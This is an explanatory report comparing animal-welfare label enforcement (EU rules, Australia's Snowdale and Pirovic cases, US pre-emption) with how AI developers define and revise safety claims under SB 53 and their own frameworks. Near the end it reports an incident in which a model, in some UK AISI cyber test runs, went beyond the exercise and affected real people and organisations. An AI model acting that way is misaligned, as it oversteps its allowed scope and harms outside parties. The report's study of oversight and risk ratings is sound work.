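In the European Union, Commission Regulation 543/2008 set numerical requirements for free-range poultry meat. Chickens needed continuous daytime access to an open-air run for at least half their lives. The run had to be mainly covered with vegetation and provide at least 1 square metre (about 11 square feet) per chicken, or 4 square metres per turkey. The house's openings had to total at least 4 metres in length for every 100 square metres of floor, so a house of 1,000 square metres needed at least 40 metres of openings.

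The regulation also reserved two terms, "traditional free range" and "free range – total freedom", for farms that did more. This partly answers FSIS's concern that a fixed definition would leave better producers with no way to stand out, but shoppers then have to learn what each term means.

Bird flu exposed a weakness in the European standard. When authorities ordered farmers to keep poultry indoors, the 2008 regulation let them keep using the free-range label for up to 12 weeks. Free-range chickens could be slaughtered at eight weeks, so a whole flock could have been sold as free-range without ever going outside. For eggs, the EU replaced a 16-week limit in 2023 with an exception that lasts as long as the official restriction. These exceptions protect farmers from losing money through no fault of their own, but the label then describes how the birds would normally have lived.

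Australia set a national standard for free-range eggs in 2017, after regulators had taken several producers to court. Since April 2018, hens must have "meaningful and regular access" to an outdoor range, with no more than 10,000 hens per hectare, and the pack must state the density. Critics, including the consumer group Choice, thought the limit far too loose and preferred the 1,500 hens per hectare in an older model code, which gives each hen almost 7 square metres instead of 1.

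The disclosure rule makes the high limit less harmful. A farm with 1,500 hens per hectare can print that number, and a shopper can compare it with the 10,000 on the next carton. But density doesn't show how many hens use the land, and a shopper who doesn't know the range of possible figures may think 10,000 per hectare is spacious.

### The claims side by side

The last column of the table lists only failures that someone has found or weaknesses visible in the rule. Readers can't use it to rank the claims from best to worst, because researchers tested cattle for antibiotics but did not measure yards in the same way.

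| Claim | Definition | Main check | Observed failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Humanely raised" (US) | The company's or certifier's own | FSIS reads documents before sale | No application found for 48 of 97 claims, and 34 more judged poorly supported |
| "Free range" poultry (US) | Short guidance definition | FSIS reads documents before sale | No minimum space or door size, and no records found for 17 of 88 products |
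| "Pasture raised" poultry (US) | Guidance definition since 2024 | FSIS reads documents before sale | Proof of time on pasture encouraged but not required |
| "Raised without antibiotics" (US) | Clear guidance definition | FSIS reads documents before sale, with one exploratory round of testing | Residues in 37 of 189 cattle, and no penalties |
| "Product of USA" | Codified, with compliance from 2026 | Company records, open to inspection | Only 16% of shoppers understood the old rule; too early to judge the new one |
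| "Organic" poultry (US) | Codified | Independent certification | Porches long accepted as outdoor access, and some new rules delayed to 2029 |
| Free-range poultry (EU, 2008 rules) | Codified, with figures for space, plants and openings | Official and delegated inspection | Label could stay on birds kept indoors during bird flu |
| Free-range eggs (Australia) | Codified, with a density limit | Density on the pack, backed by consumer law | Limit of 10,000 hens per hectare, which critics consider too loose |

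## Can the general law against deception do the work of a definition?

The law may not need the detailed definition of "free range" that FSIS's critics want. Misleading advertising is already illegal, so a court can give an undefined term its ordinary meaning and ask whether the product fits. If people who buy free-range eggs expect the hens to go outside, the seller's hens have to go outside, even if official guidance leaves questions about doors and yards open. This would also deal with FSIS's main objection to codifying the term, because a court can apply whatever meaning buyers give it at the time. Nor could a producer get around the law by printing "free roaming" instead.

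The general law against deception can do the work of a definition only if somebody has the right to sue, can prove what happened on the farm, and can win enough to deter cheating. Australia's regulator met the first two conditions, but American poultry buyers usually lack the right to sue.

### Australia's test: most hens on most days

Australia had no national standard for free-range eggs until 2018. Before then, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the country's consumer law, relied on a general ban on misleading conduct. Some of its cases were simple, such as a 2012 case against a seller who described caged eggs as free range. Others were harder because the hens lived in barns with openings to the outside, so the farms might well have met an access rule like FSIS's.

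In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Pirovic Enterprises Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2014), one of the harder cases, the Federal Court of Australia treated "free range" as a claim to buyers that the hens were able to go out and roam on any ordinary day, and that most of them did so on most ordinary days. A day was not ordinary if the weather was dangerous, predators were about or the hens were on medication, so a farmer could shut the hens in during a storm without misleading buyers.

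Pirovic's hens did not meet the test. One of its barns had more than 3,400 hens for each metre of opening. The company admitted misleading buyers and agreed to a penalty of A$300,000, less than the roughly A$380,000 a year it had been making from the eggs. Yet most of its competitors farmed in much the same way, and the industry's own body had reviewed and cleared the labels. The judge accepted that Pirovic had not been indifferent to the rules, but the labels were still misleading. The industry's understanding of "free range" was no defence when buyers understood the term differently.

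The ACCC won another case on nearly the same test against Free Range Egg Farms, which sold the Ecoeggs, Port Stephens and Field Fresh brands. The Federal Court of Australia found the problem in one barn at one farm and in every barn at another. The penalty was again A$300,000.

### The Snowdale trial

Unlike those two producers, Snowdale Holdings, one of the largest sellers of free-range eggs in Western Australia, disputed what "free range" meant. The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Snowdale Holdings Pty Ltd* (2016) shows in detail how a court can work out the meaning of a loose term. Snowdale's main sheds were almost 100 metres long and held up to 18,000 hens each. Until July 2013 they had at most five openings, all on one side.

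Snowdale argued that access was enough. It cited the state's official poultry code, under which free-range birds are housed in sheds and "have access to an outdoor range". This is close to FSIS's position on chicken. The judge rejected Snowdale's argument. He asked what a significant number of egg buyers might reasonably take the words to mean, and accepted that there could be more than one answer. The seller was liable if any of the reasonable meanings was false, so under this rule a vague term is a risk for the seller.

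The judge decided what "free range" meant to buyers without a survey. He noted that free-range eggs sat on the shelf beside cheaper "barn laid" and "cage free" ones, so buyers had to be paying for something more than the absence of a cage. He also relied on Snowdale's own cartons, which made that meaning hard for Snowdale to deny. One showed a single hen in a green field that stretched to the horizon, and others had love hearts, smiling eggs and a small prairie-style barn.

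Snowdale also complained that "most hens on most days" gave absurd results. Suppose that 4,001 hens out of 8,000 go outside on six days out of ten, and none go out on the other four. The label is true, and the hens make 24,006 trips in total. If about 2,400 hens go out on each of the ten days, the total is almost the same but the label is false. The judge dismissed this a little too quickly as semantic manoeuvring. The arithmetic is correct, and a threshold at half of the flock is somewhat arbitrary. But any threshold produces cases like this, and Snowdale's hens fell far short of this one.

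To show how many hens went outside, the ACCC relied on an animal expert, Raf Freire, and on people who had visited or looked over the fence. Freire estimated that about 4% of a flock would be outside at any one time. Because different hens go out at different hours, he multiplied this by between two and five to estimate how many went out during the day. In a flock of 17,000, that meant 680 hens outside at once and between 1,360 and 3,400 over the day, or 20% at most. The judge accepted no estimate above a quarter of a flock for an ordinary day. The owner had told council officers in April 2013 that hens raised in the shed don't go out when offered a range.

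A closer case would have been much harder to prove. If 15% of the hens had been outside at any one time, Freire's multiplier would have put the share that went out over the day anywhere from 30% to 75%, and the court could not have said whether it was more than half. The electronic tags that researchers use would settle the question, but a regulator watching from a neighbour's land can't fit them to the hens.

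The trial also showed that a producer's written account of its farms can be inaccurate. Under Australian law, the ACCC can order a seller to substantiate a claim. Snowdale's written reply to such an order overstated its outdoor areas by between 22% and 37% at one farm and by about 50% at the other, as the owner admitted under cross-examination. FSIS approves American free-range labels based on similar written accounts, without any cross-examination of the farmers.

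### Was the penalty large enough?

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Snowdale Holdings Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2017), the Commission and Snowdale first agreed on a penalty of A$500,000. The judge explained why he had thought this too low. Snowdale had sold about five million dozen eggs as free range between April 2011 and December 2013, and shoppers had paid A$1.00 to A$1.70 a dozen more than for barn-laid eggs, so they had overpaid by A$5 million to A$8.5 million. The parties then agreed on A$750,000, which the judge accepted, along with A$300,000 for the Commission's costs.

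Even the higher figure was less than Snowdale had gained. The judge estimated that the company earned an extra A$1.7 million to A$1.95 million from retailers alone, and perhaps another A$1 million or more from selling direct to the public. The penalty and costs together came to A$1.05 million. Snowdale had some extra expenses for its free-range hens, but it could not quantify them and the judge gave them little weight. In the earlier worked example, the fine had to be much larger than the saving because producers rarely get caught. Snowdale was caught and lost after a 12-day trial, but it still had to pay less than its extra revenue.

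The court also ordered Snowdale to publish corrective notices on its website and in a newspaper, and barred it from making the claim falsely for up to three years. Snowdale had already moved its free-range hens to new sheds, where about 310 hens shared each metre of opening, compared with roughly 1,800 before. Its free-range sales then at least doubled. Snowdale's practice improved without a codified definition or any change to the label's wording.

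The ACCC opened an investigation into Snowdale in 2011 and dropped it, sued in December 2013, and did not get its penalty until July 2017. The case settled the matter for only one company in one state. In 2018 a national standard replaced this case-by-case approach. It limits the number of hens per hectare and requires that hens have regular access to the range and be able to roam and forage there. But it sets a lower bar than the general law had, because it does not require most hens to go outside on most days.

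### Why American chicken buyers rarely get to court

American states also ban deceptive selling, and many let shoppers sue. But the Poultry Products Inspection Act bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. This is pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting or additional state law. Suppose a shopper sues a chicken company in California because its free-range birds never went outside, but FSIS had approved the label. If the shopper won, California would in effect be imposing a different requirement by forbidding a label that the federal government allows. The court therefore dismisses the case without considering whether the birds went outside.

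The leading ruling concerns beef, which falls under a parallel statute with the same kind of clause. In Thornton v. Tyson Foods, a shopper and a rancher sued over "Product of the USA" labels on beef from imported cattle. In 2022, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit because FSIS had approved the labels, even though the agency had conceded in 2020 that its policy on that claim might be confusing shoppers. FSIS tightened the rule in 2024.

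The protection has limits. In Cohen v. ConAgra Brands, a 2021 case about frozen chicken, the Ninth Circuit required the company to produce evidence that FSIS had reviewed and approved its label. It also treated statements on the company's website as unprotected. The evidence requirement could matter a good deal, because FSIS could not find many of the applications that the Animal Welfare Institute asked for. A company whose approval file is missing may have trouble proving that it was entitled to the protection. Alonzo-Mayland, in *Costco Chicken Case Highlights Food Labeling Lessons*, also warns companies that claims that comply with regulations can still draw lawsuits, because plaintiffs attack the whole package rather than a single statement.

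The underlying rules in Australia and the US were surprisingly similar. Western Australia's code and FSIS's guidance both made outdoor access the test. But complying with the code was no defence in Perth, while a US producer that shows FSIS the same facts gets an approval that blocks most buyers' lawsuits.

### The buyer who learned too much

Shoppers who cannot sue the company might sue the agency for approving the label, but *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Vilsack*, a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., shows how hard that is. Marie Mastracco regularly bought Perdue's Fresh Line chicken breasts for her sick and elderly dog. The pack had the words "raised cage free" and showed cartoon chickens outside a barn under a full sun. She took this to mean that the birds roamed on pasture. According to the complaint, the birds spent their whole lives indoors.

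The Animal Legal Defense Fund, of which she was a member, asked FSIS in 2020 to reject such labels. FSIS refused, saying that graphics are not labelling claims, although the statute's definition of "labeling" includes "graphic matter". The fund then sued.

At that stage the judges had to assume that the complaint was true, and they agreed that the picture had cost Mastracco money, which was a real injury. But the fund wanted an order about future labels, so it had to show that she was likely to suffer the injury again. She now knew how Perdue raised the birds, so the picture would not mislead her if she bought Fresh Line again. Because the court would not count harm that she brought on herself, she had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case.

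Her second complaint was that FSIS never checked pictures on any poultry label, so she could not trust the other brands. The government replied that she could ignore the pictures and read the words. The court disagreed, noting that the words "cage free" on this pack had made her misunderstanding worse. But this claim failed too, because the fund had not named any other product with a picture of how its birds lived. Judge Gregory Katsas joined the ruling but doubted that a cartoon counts as a statement about how birds are raised.

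The reasoning on the first claim is legally orthodox, but it leaves shoppers in a strange position. A buyer who still believes the picture has no reason to sue, and once she learns the truth, the picture can no longer mislead her. She would then normally ask the company for her money back, but pre-emption is an obstacle to that.

The gap in the second claim was easier to fill. According to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Challenging USDA for Approving Deceptive Chicken and Turkey Product Labeling* (2025), the fund sued again on 18 February 2025, this time with two individual members and examples of outdoor pictures on several other chicken and turkey labels. The case went to Judge Ana Reyes in Washington (PacerMonitor, 2025). The fund calls such suits one of the few ways left to challenge these labels directly, because federal law pre-empts the state claims. Even if the fund won, FSIS would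 only have to look at the pictures and could then approve them.

### Egg cartons

FSIS does not approve labels on eggs sold in their shells, so egg companies don't have this protection. In 2020 a federal judge in New York allowed buyers to pursue deception claims over Nellie's free-range eggs, whose cartons showed hens in open grass. The buyers said the hens lived in crowded sheds. If the product had been chicken with an FSIS-approved label, the judge would probably have dismissed the case.

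A claim that gets past that stage can still fail. Buyers in California and New York sued the company behind the Happy Egg brand over cartons that described the hens as "pasture raised on over 8 acres". Law360's *Happy Egg Breaks 'Pasture Raised' False Ad Class At 9th Circ* reports that the Ninth Circuit threw out the certification that had let them sue as a group. The ruling did not address whether the hens had their eight acres. But few people will hire a lawyer over a dollar or two on a carton of eggs, so a group action is usually the only kind worth bringing. The ACCC did not have this problem, because a regulator can bring a single case covering five million cartons.

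### Enforcement against AI companies

No federal agency approves safety claims for general-purpose AI models before release, so in this respect developers are like the egg companies. The closest American parallel to the Australian cases is the Texas attorney general's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than one in 100,000.

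The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and had misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertised such a rate in future, it would explain what the rate meant and how it was calculated. The settlement did not establish a correct figure, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as "severe", which Pieces had defined for itself. Still, the state had a specific claim to investigate because Pieces had given a number.

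The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising nationally, has brought several cases of the same sort.

| Company and claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Workado (2025): its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Independent testing found 53% on general content | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence; notice to customers |
| IntelliVision (order final in 2025): its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | The company had no adequate evidence for this | No unsupported claims about accuracy or bias |
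| Evolv (2024): its AI scanners would detect weapons in schools | The scanners missed weapons and stopped pupils over harmless items | Some schools could cancel their contracts; no unsupported claims |
| NGL (2024): AI moderation kept bullying off an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers | Bullying was common on the app | $5 million, and a ban on offering the app to under-18s |

All four cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations. The case against Workado was the easiest to prove, because anyone could run the detector on a set of texts and count the mistakes. A claim of "no bias" is nearly as easy to disprove, since it fails if a tester finds any difference between groups. Only NGL had to pay, and its case involved other charges too, including fake messages sent to users. The other three mostly had to promise to stop making the unsupported claims, a milder outcome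 than Snowdale's.

Private suits have mostly followed a death or serious injury. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of its Character.AI chatbots, killed himself. Her complaint alleged that app stores had listed the product as suitable for children as young as 12, and that some characters presented themselves as real people or therapists. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one for deceptive practices, though the case was mainly about a dangerous product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether anyone had misrepresented the app as fit for children.

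None of these cases concerned the kind of statement that the largest developers make about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risk, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A customer who feels misled has to use the general law, under which American courts excuse puffery, meaning boasts so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on them. That probably protects a company that calls its model "responsible", but not one that claims a 98% success rate.

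Anthropic's description of Fable 5 as "safe for general use" falls somewhere in between. An Australian judge might ask what a significant number of users would reasonably understand by it, as the judge did in Snowdale. But that judge could infer a meaning from the price premium, the rival categories on the shelf and the picture of a cheerful hen on the carton, and then test the claim against witnesses' counts of hens. With "safe", a court would first have to choose among many possible dangers and then decide how often a model may go wrong before the word becomes false. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor is easier to test, because the two models can be compared on the same tasks.

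A rating such as "low" is the hardest claim to challenge, because it is the company's opinion of its own evidence. In American securities law, for example, an investor who challenges a statement of opinion generally has to show that the company did not believe it or made it misleading by leaving out facts. A developer that publishes a long risk report alongside its rating partly protects itself against the accusation that it left out facts, but also gives critics the facts they would need to make that accusation.

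## Who decides what an AI safety claim means?

Each developer mostly decides for itself what its safety claims mean. OpenAI wrote the test a model must meet to count as "Critical", and Anthropic chose to sum up its evidence in words such as "low". Each company can revise its terms and applies them to its own models. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, but lets them decide most of its content.

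METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a document, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first and many companies modelled theirs on it. But the documents still don't use the same terms, as a comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's shows.

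### What "high", "critical" and "low" refer to

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" as capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and "Critical" as capability that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, but good safeguards don't lower its level.

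Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to assessing the risk that remains "after accounting for our mitigations", and the company's ratings describe that remaining risk. The policy sets capability thresholds but does not define "low" or "very low", whereas even "free range" has a one-line official standard.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the same model, which could break into well-defended computer systems but had excellent safeguards. OpenAI would call it "Critical", Anthropic might rate its risk "low", and both could be right. Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks that the model could cross.

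Thresholds are easier to compare than ratings. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's policy both base a threshold on whether a model would substantially help people with basic technical training produce known weapons.

The companies have also treated doubt differently. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal test results and experts' assessments that it could not "rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and it tightened its controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

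Anthropic faced similar doubt that February over a threshold for models that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and called its judgement more subjective than it would like. OpenAI, by contrast, treated a model as Critical because it could not rule that level out. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution. It has been more cautious about biology, where it adopted stronger safeguards without being sure that its models had crossed the relevant threshold.

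| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the label rates | What the model can do, before safeguards | The risk that remains after safeguards |
| Main terms | "High" and "Critical", each with a written test | "Low" and "very low", with no written definition |
| Evidence | Internal evaluations and expert judgement | Evaluations, plus an argument about how well the safeguards work |
| Who makes the final decision | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
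| Who can change the document | Company leadership, advised by the same group | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic needs the trust and the board to approve a risk report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

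Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic therefore helps decide whether outsiders must review its own risk reports, although since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review.

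### How the terms have changed

OpenAI changed the meaning of "High" in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. The change was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's original 2023 framework scored models after safeguards, so good enough safeguards could bring a dangerous model down to "medium". Under the new framework, OpenAI scores the model's capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are adequate. Still, the new rules allowed OpenAI to release a "High" model, which its rules had prohibited a year earlier.

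OpenAI also said it might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would instead address the problem by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Either way, a statement that a model is below High in every tracked category no longer covers persuasion.

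Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version "isn't much of a commitment" because it was vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The critic also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model, which it had to do sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company would revise the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that breach and Astra's test results had made the work more urgent.

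A developer knows most about a danger when one of its models reaches the top level, which is also when a lenient rule would benefit it most. In August, at least, OpenAI added restrictions, pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and introducing monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

Anthropic made a more awkward change in May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3. ASL-3 was the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had then defined in detail. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders of any kind. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

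Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick the model than steal it. That is plausible, but the timing looks bad, and "ASL-3" required less after the change than before. This resembles label drift, although here the written standard itself became weaker. The change does not show whether Anthropic's actual security also weakened, since the company had not been operating under ASL-3 until then.

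The largest revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high.

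Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They noted that a footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company probably wouldn't keep. They also said the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have meant costly safeguards or a pause. Unlike a poultry producer, who gains by claiming "free range", an AI developer could save a great deal by not applying a label to its model.

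Under the new policy, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". They also worry that other companies will use the policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

The February rewrite also removed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, two weeks after Anthropic had said it was getting hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. Under the old policy, if a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold was much higher, requiring AI to compress two years of progress into one.

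Anthropic has since redefined that threshold twice. In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In the current policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

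In July, Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose progress stays at ninefold a year with AI's help but would have fallen to threefold without it. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress make a ninefold gain, yet the model remains below the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. This is defensible, but someone who read "below the threshold" in May could reasonably have thought it ruled out such a case.

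Some of the changes made the policy stricter. The trust gained its right to request outside reviews in April, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose when it redacts a public risk report. Anthropic records each revision in a public changelog, usually with reasons, whereas the Animal Welfare Institute had to piece together the history of "free range" from leaflets, web pages and emails.

### What California's SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

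SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), puts most of the duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

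The law does define "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

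The developer decides almost everything else. It has to describe its thresholds, but the law does not set them or specify which tests to use or what safeguards a dangerous model needs. It also has to describe its approach to outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. An AI risk level is therefore more like "humanely raised" than "free range", because the company writes the definition and must publish it.

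Anthropic supported the bill. In a post about its compliance, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures developers' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". A developer can still abandon a commitment if it publishes a new framework and its reasons for the change.

Anthropic also keeps two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements and a Responsible Scaling Policy that remains voluntary. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the voluntary policy. The voluntary policy also does not use the legal definition of catastrophic risk, and reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 60 people could therefore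 be catastrophic under California law but not under the policy. Readers who see that Anthropic rates catastrophic risk as "low" need to know which definition it is using.

It is unclear whether the legal duty to follow a published framework extends to the voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote a separate document, which suggests it thinks the duty does not. But the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and California's attorney general could argue that the policy fits that definition. The ban on misleading statements applies to what Anthropic says about catastrophic risk in either document.

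Enforcement depends on someone noticing a problem. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The attorney general would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law does protect whistleblowers who work on the most serious risks, who are probably the most likely to know that a company has ignored its own framework.

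### What the legislature took out

California had considered stronger rules in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 was its narrower successor. In July 2025, a state assembly committee proposed adding annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

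By September, legislators had removed the audits. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them among the provisions removed or weakened to address opponents' concerns. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Developers would send a state office confidential summaries of their assessments of models used only inside the company, whereas the July version would have made them publish those assessments. The final law also dropped the July version's requirement that developers describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments.

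Even the audits would not have settled what a risk level means, because auditors would have checked each developer against its own protocol. They could have caught a company that skipped a test, but not one whose test was too easy. Organic certifiers had the same problem when they correctly approved farms with porches.

### A developer that moves its own threshold

Suppose that under a large developer's framework, a model is "High" for cyberattacks if it completes at least five of ten simulated attacks, and a High model needs extra safeguards before release. A new model completes six. On 1 March the developer raises the threshold to eight, explaining that the simulations have turned out to be much easier than attacks on real companies. On 10 March it releases the model without the extra safeguards and reports that the model is below High and that the developer has complied with its framework.

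SB 53 allows the company to change the threshold. The company has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. It has also complied with its framework, provided that the new version was in force on 10 March and that the company followed the framework's procedure for updates. If it had released the model in February, under the old threshold, it would have broken the law.

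The attorney general could still argue that the statement was misleading. That would be difficult if the company published the change on 1 March, because readers could look up what "High" now meant. But the law would let the company wait until 31 March to publish it. If it did, anyone who checked the claim in the three weeks after the release would find the old threshold of five, under which a model that completed six attacks was High. "Below High" would be true under a definition that only the company had seen. The company could reply that it acted in good faith, but it would also have to show that its statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

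The justification may be easier to challenge than the claim. If internal messages showed that staff considered the simulations realistic, and that managers had raised the threshold to meet a launch date, the published reason would be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Proving this would probably take a whistleblower. If the stated reason was sincere and reasonable, the company would have broken no law, even if outside experts thought a threshold of eight was far too high.

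### New York, the EU and a federal standard

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as California. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and penalises false statements, but lets developers set their own risk levels. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

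European Union rules leave developers somewhat less to decide. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how they can comply. Every company that signs the code must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory can drop persuasion from its own voluntary framework, as OpenAI did, but must still assess manipulation under the code.

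The code leaves the risk levels largely to developers. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, based mainly on the code, in which the developer defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. But unlike California, the EU has a regulator, the AI Office, that can demand information, evaluate a model itself and challenge the developer's reasoning. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, including for giving the regulator misleading information. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

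Anthropic wants a federal law much like California's. Its post on SB 53 described a proposal that would require the largest developers to publish a framework and system cards, and would make it illegal to lie about complying with the framework. The standards would stay flexible so that the law did not lock in particular technical methods. Such a law would require developers to be truthful but let each one define its own risk levels. ARI's complaint about verification was part of its argument against using SB 53 as the federal standard.

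## How well do AI safety claims match practice, and how do people read them?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the Anthropic risk ratings they examined most closely, but not always for the reasons Anthropic gave. The reasons matter because they determine how long a rating will stay true. Researchers know much less about how people understand AI safety claims. They have tested trust seals on the public, but apparently nobody has asked people what they think a developer means by "low" risk.

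### Anthropic's "low" rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in a 186-page report. The report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called only "Model 2", that it kept for internal use. Anthropic argued that its models probably could not misbehave seriously without leaving signs, and that it would probably notice those signs in time. It had seen some misbehaviour, but considered the expected harm from it low.

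Anthropic reasoned that the risk was "very low", but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. The main reason was an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts of those runs when it published its rating.

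Three METR researchers then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

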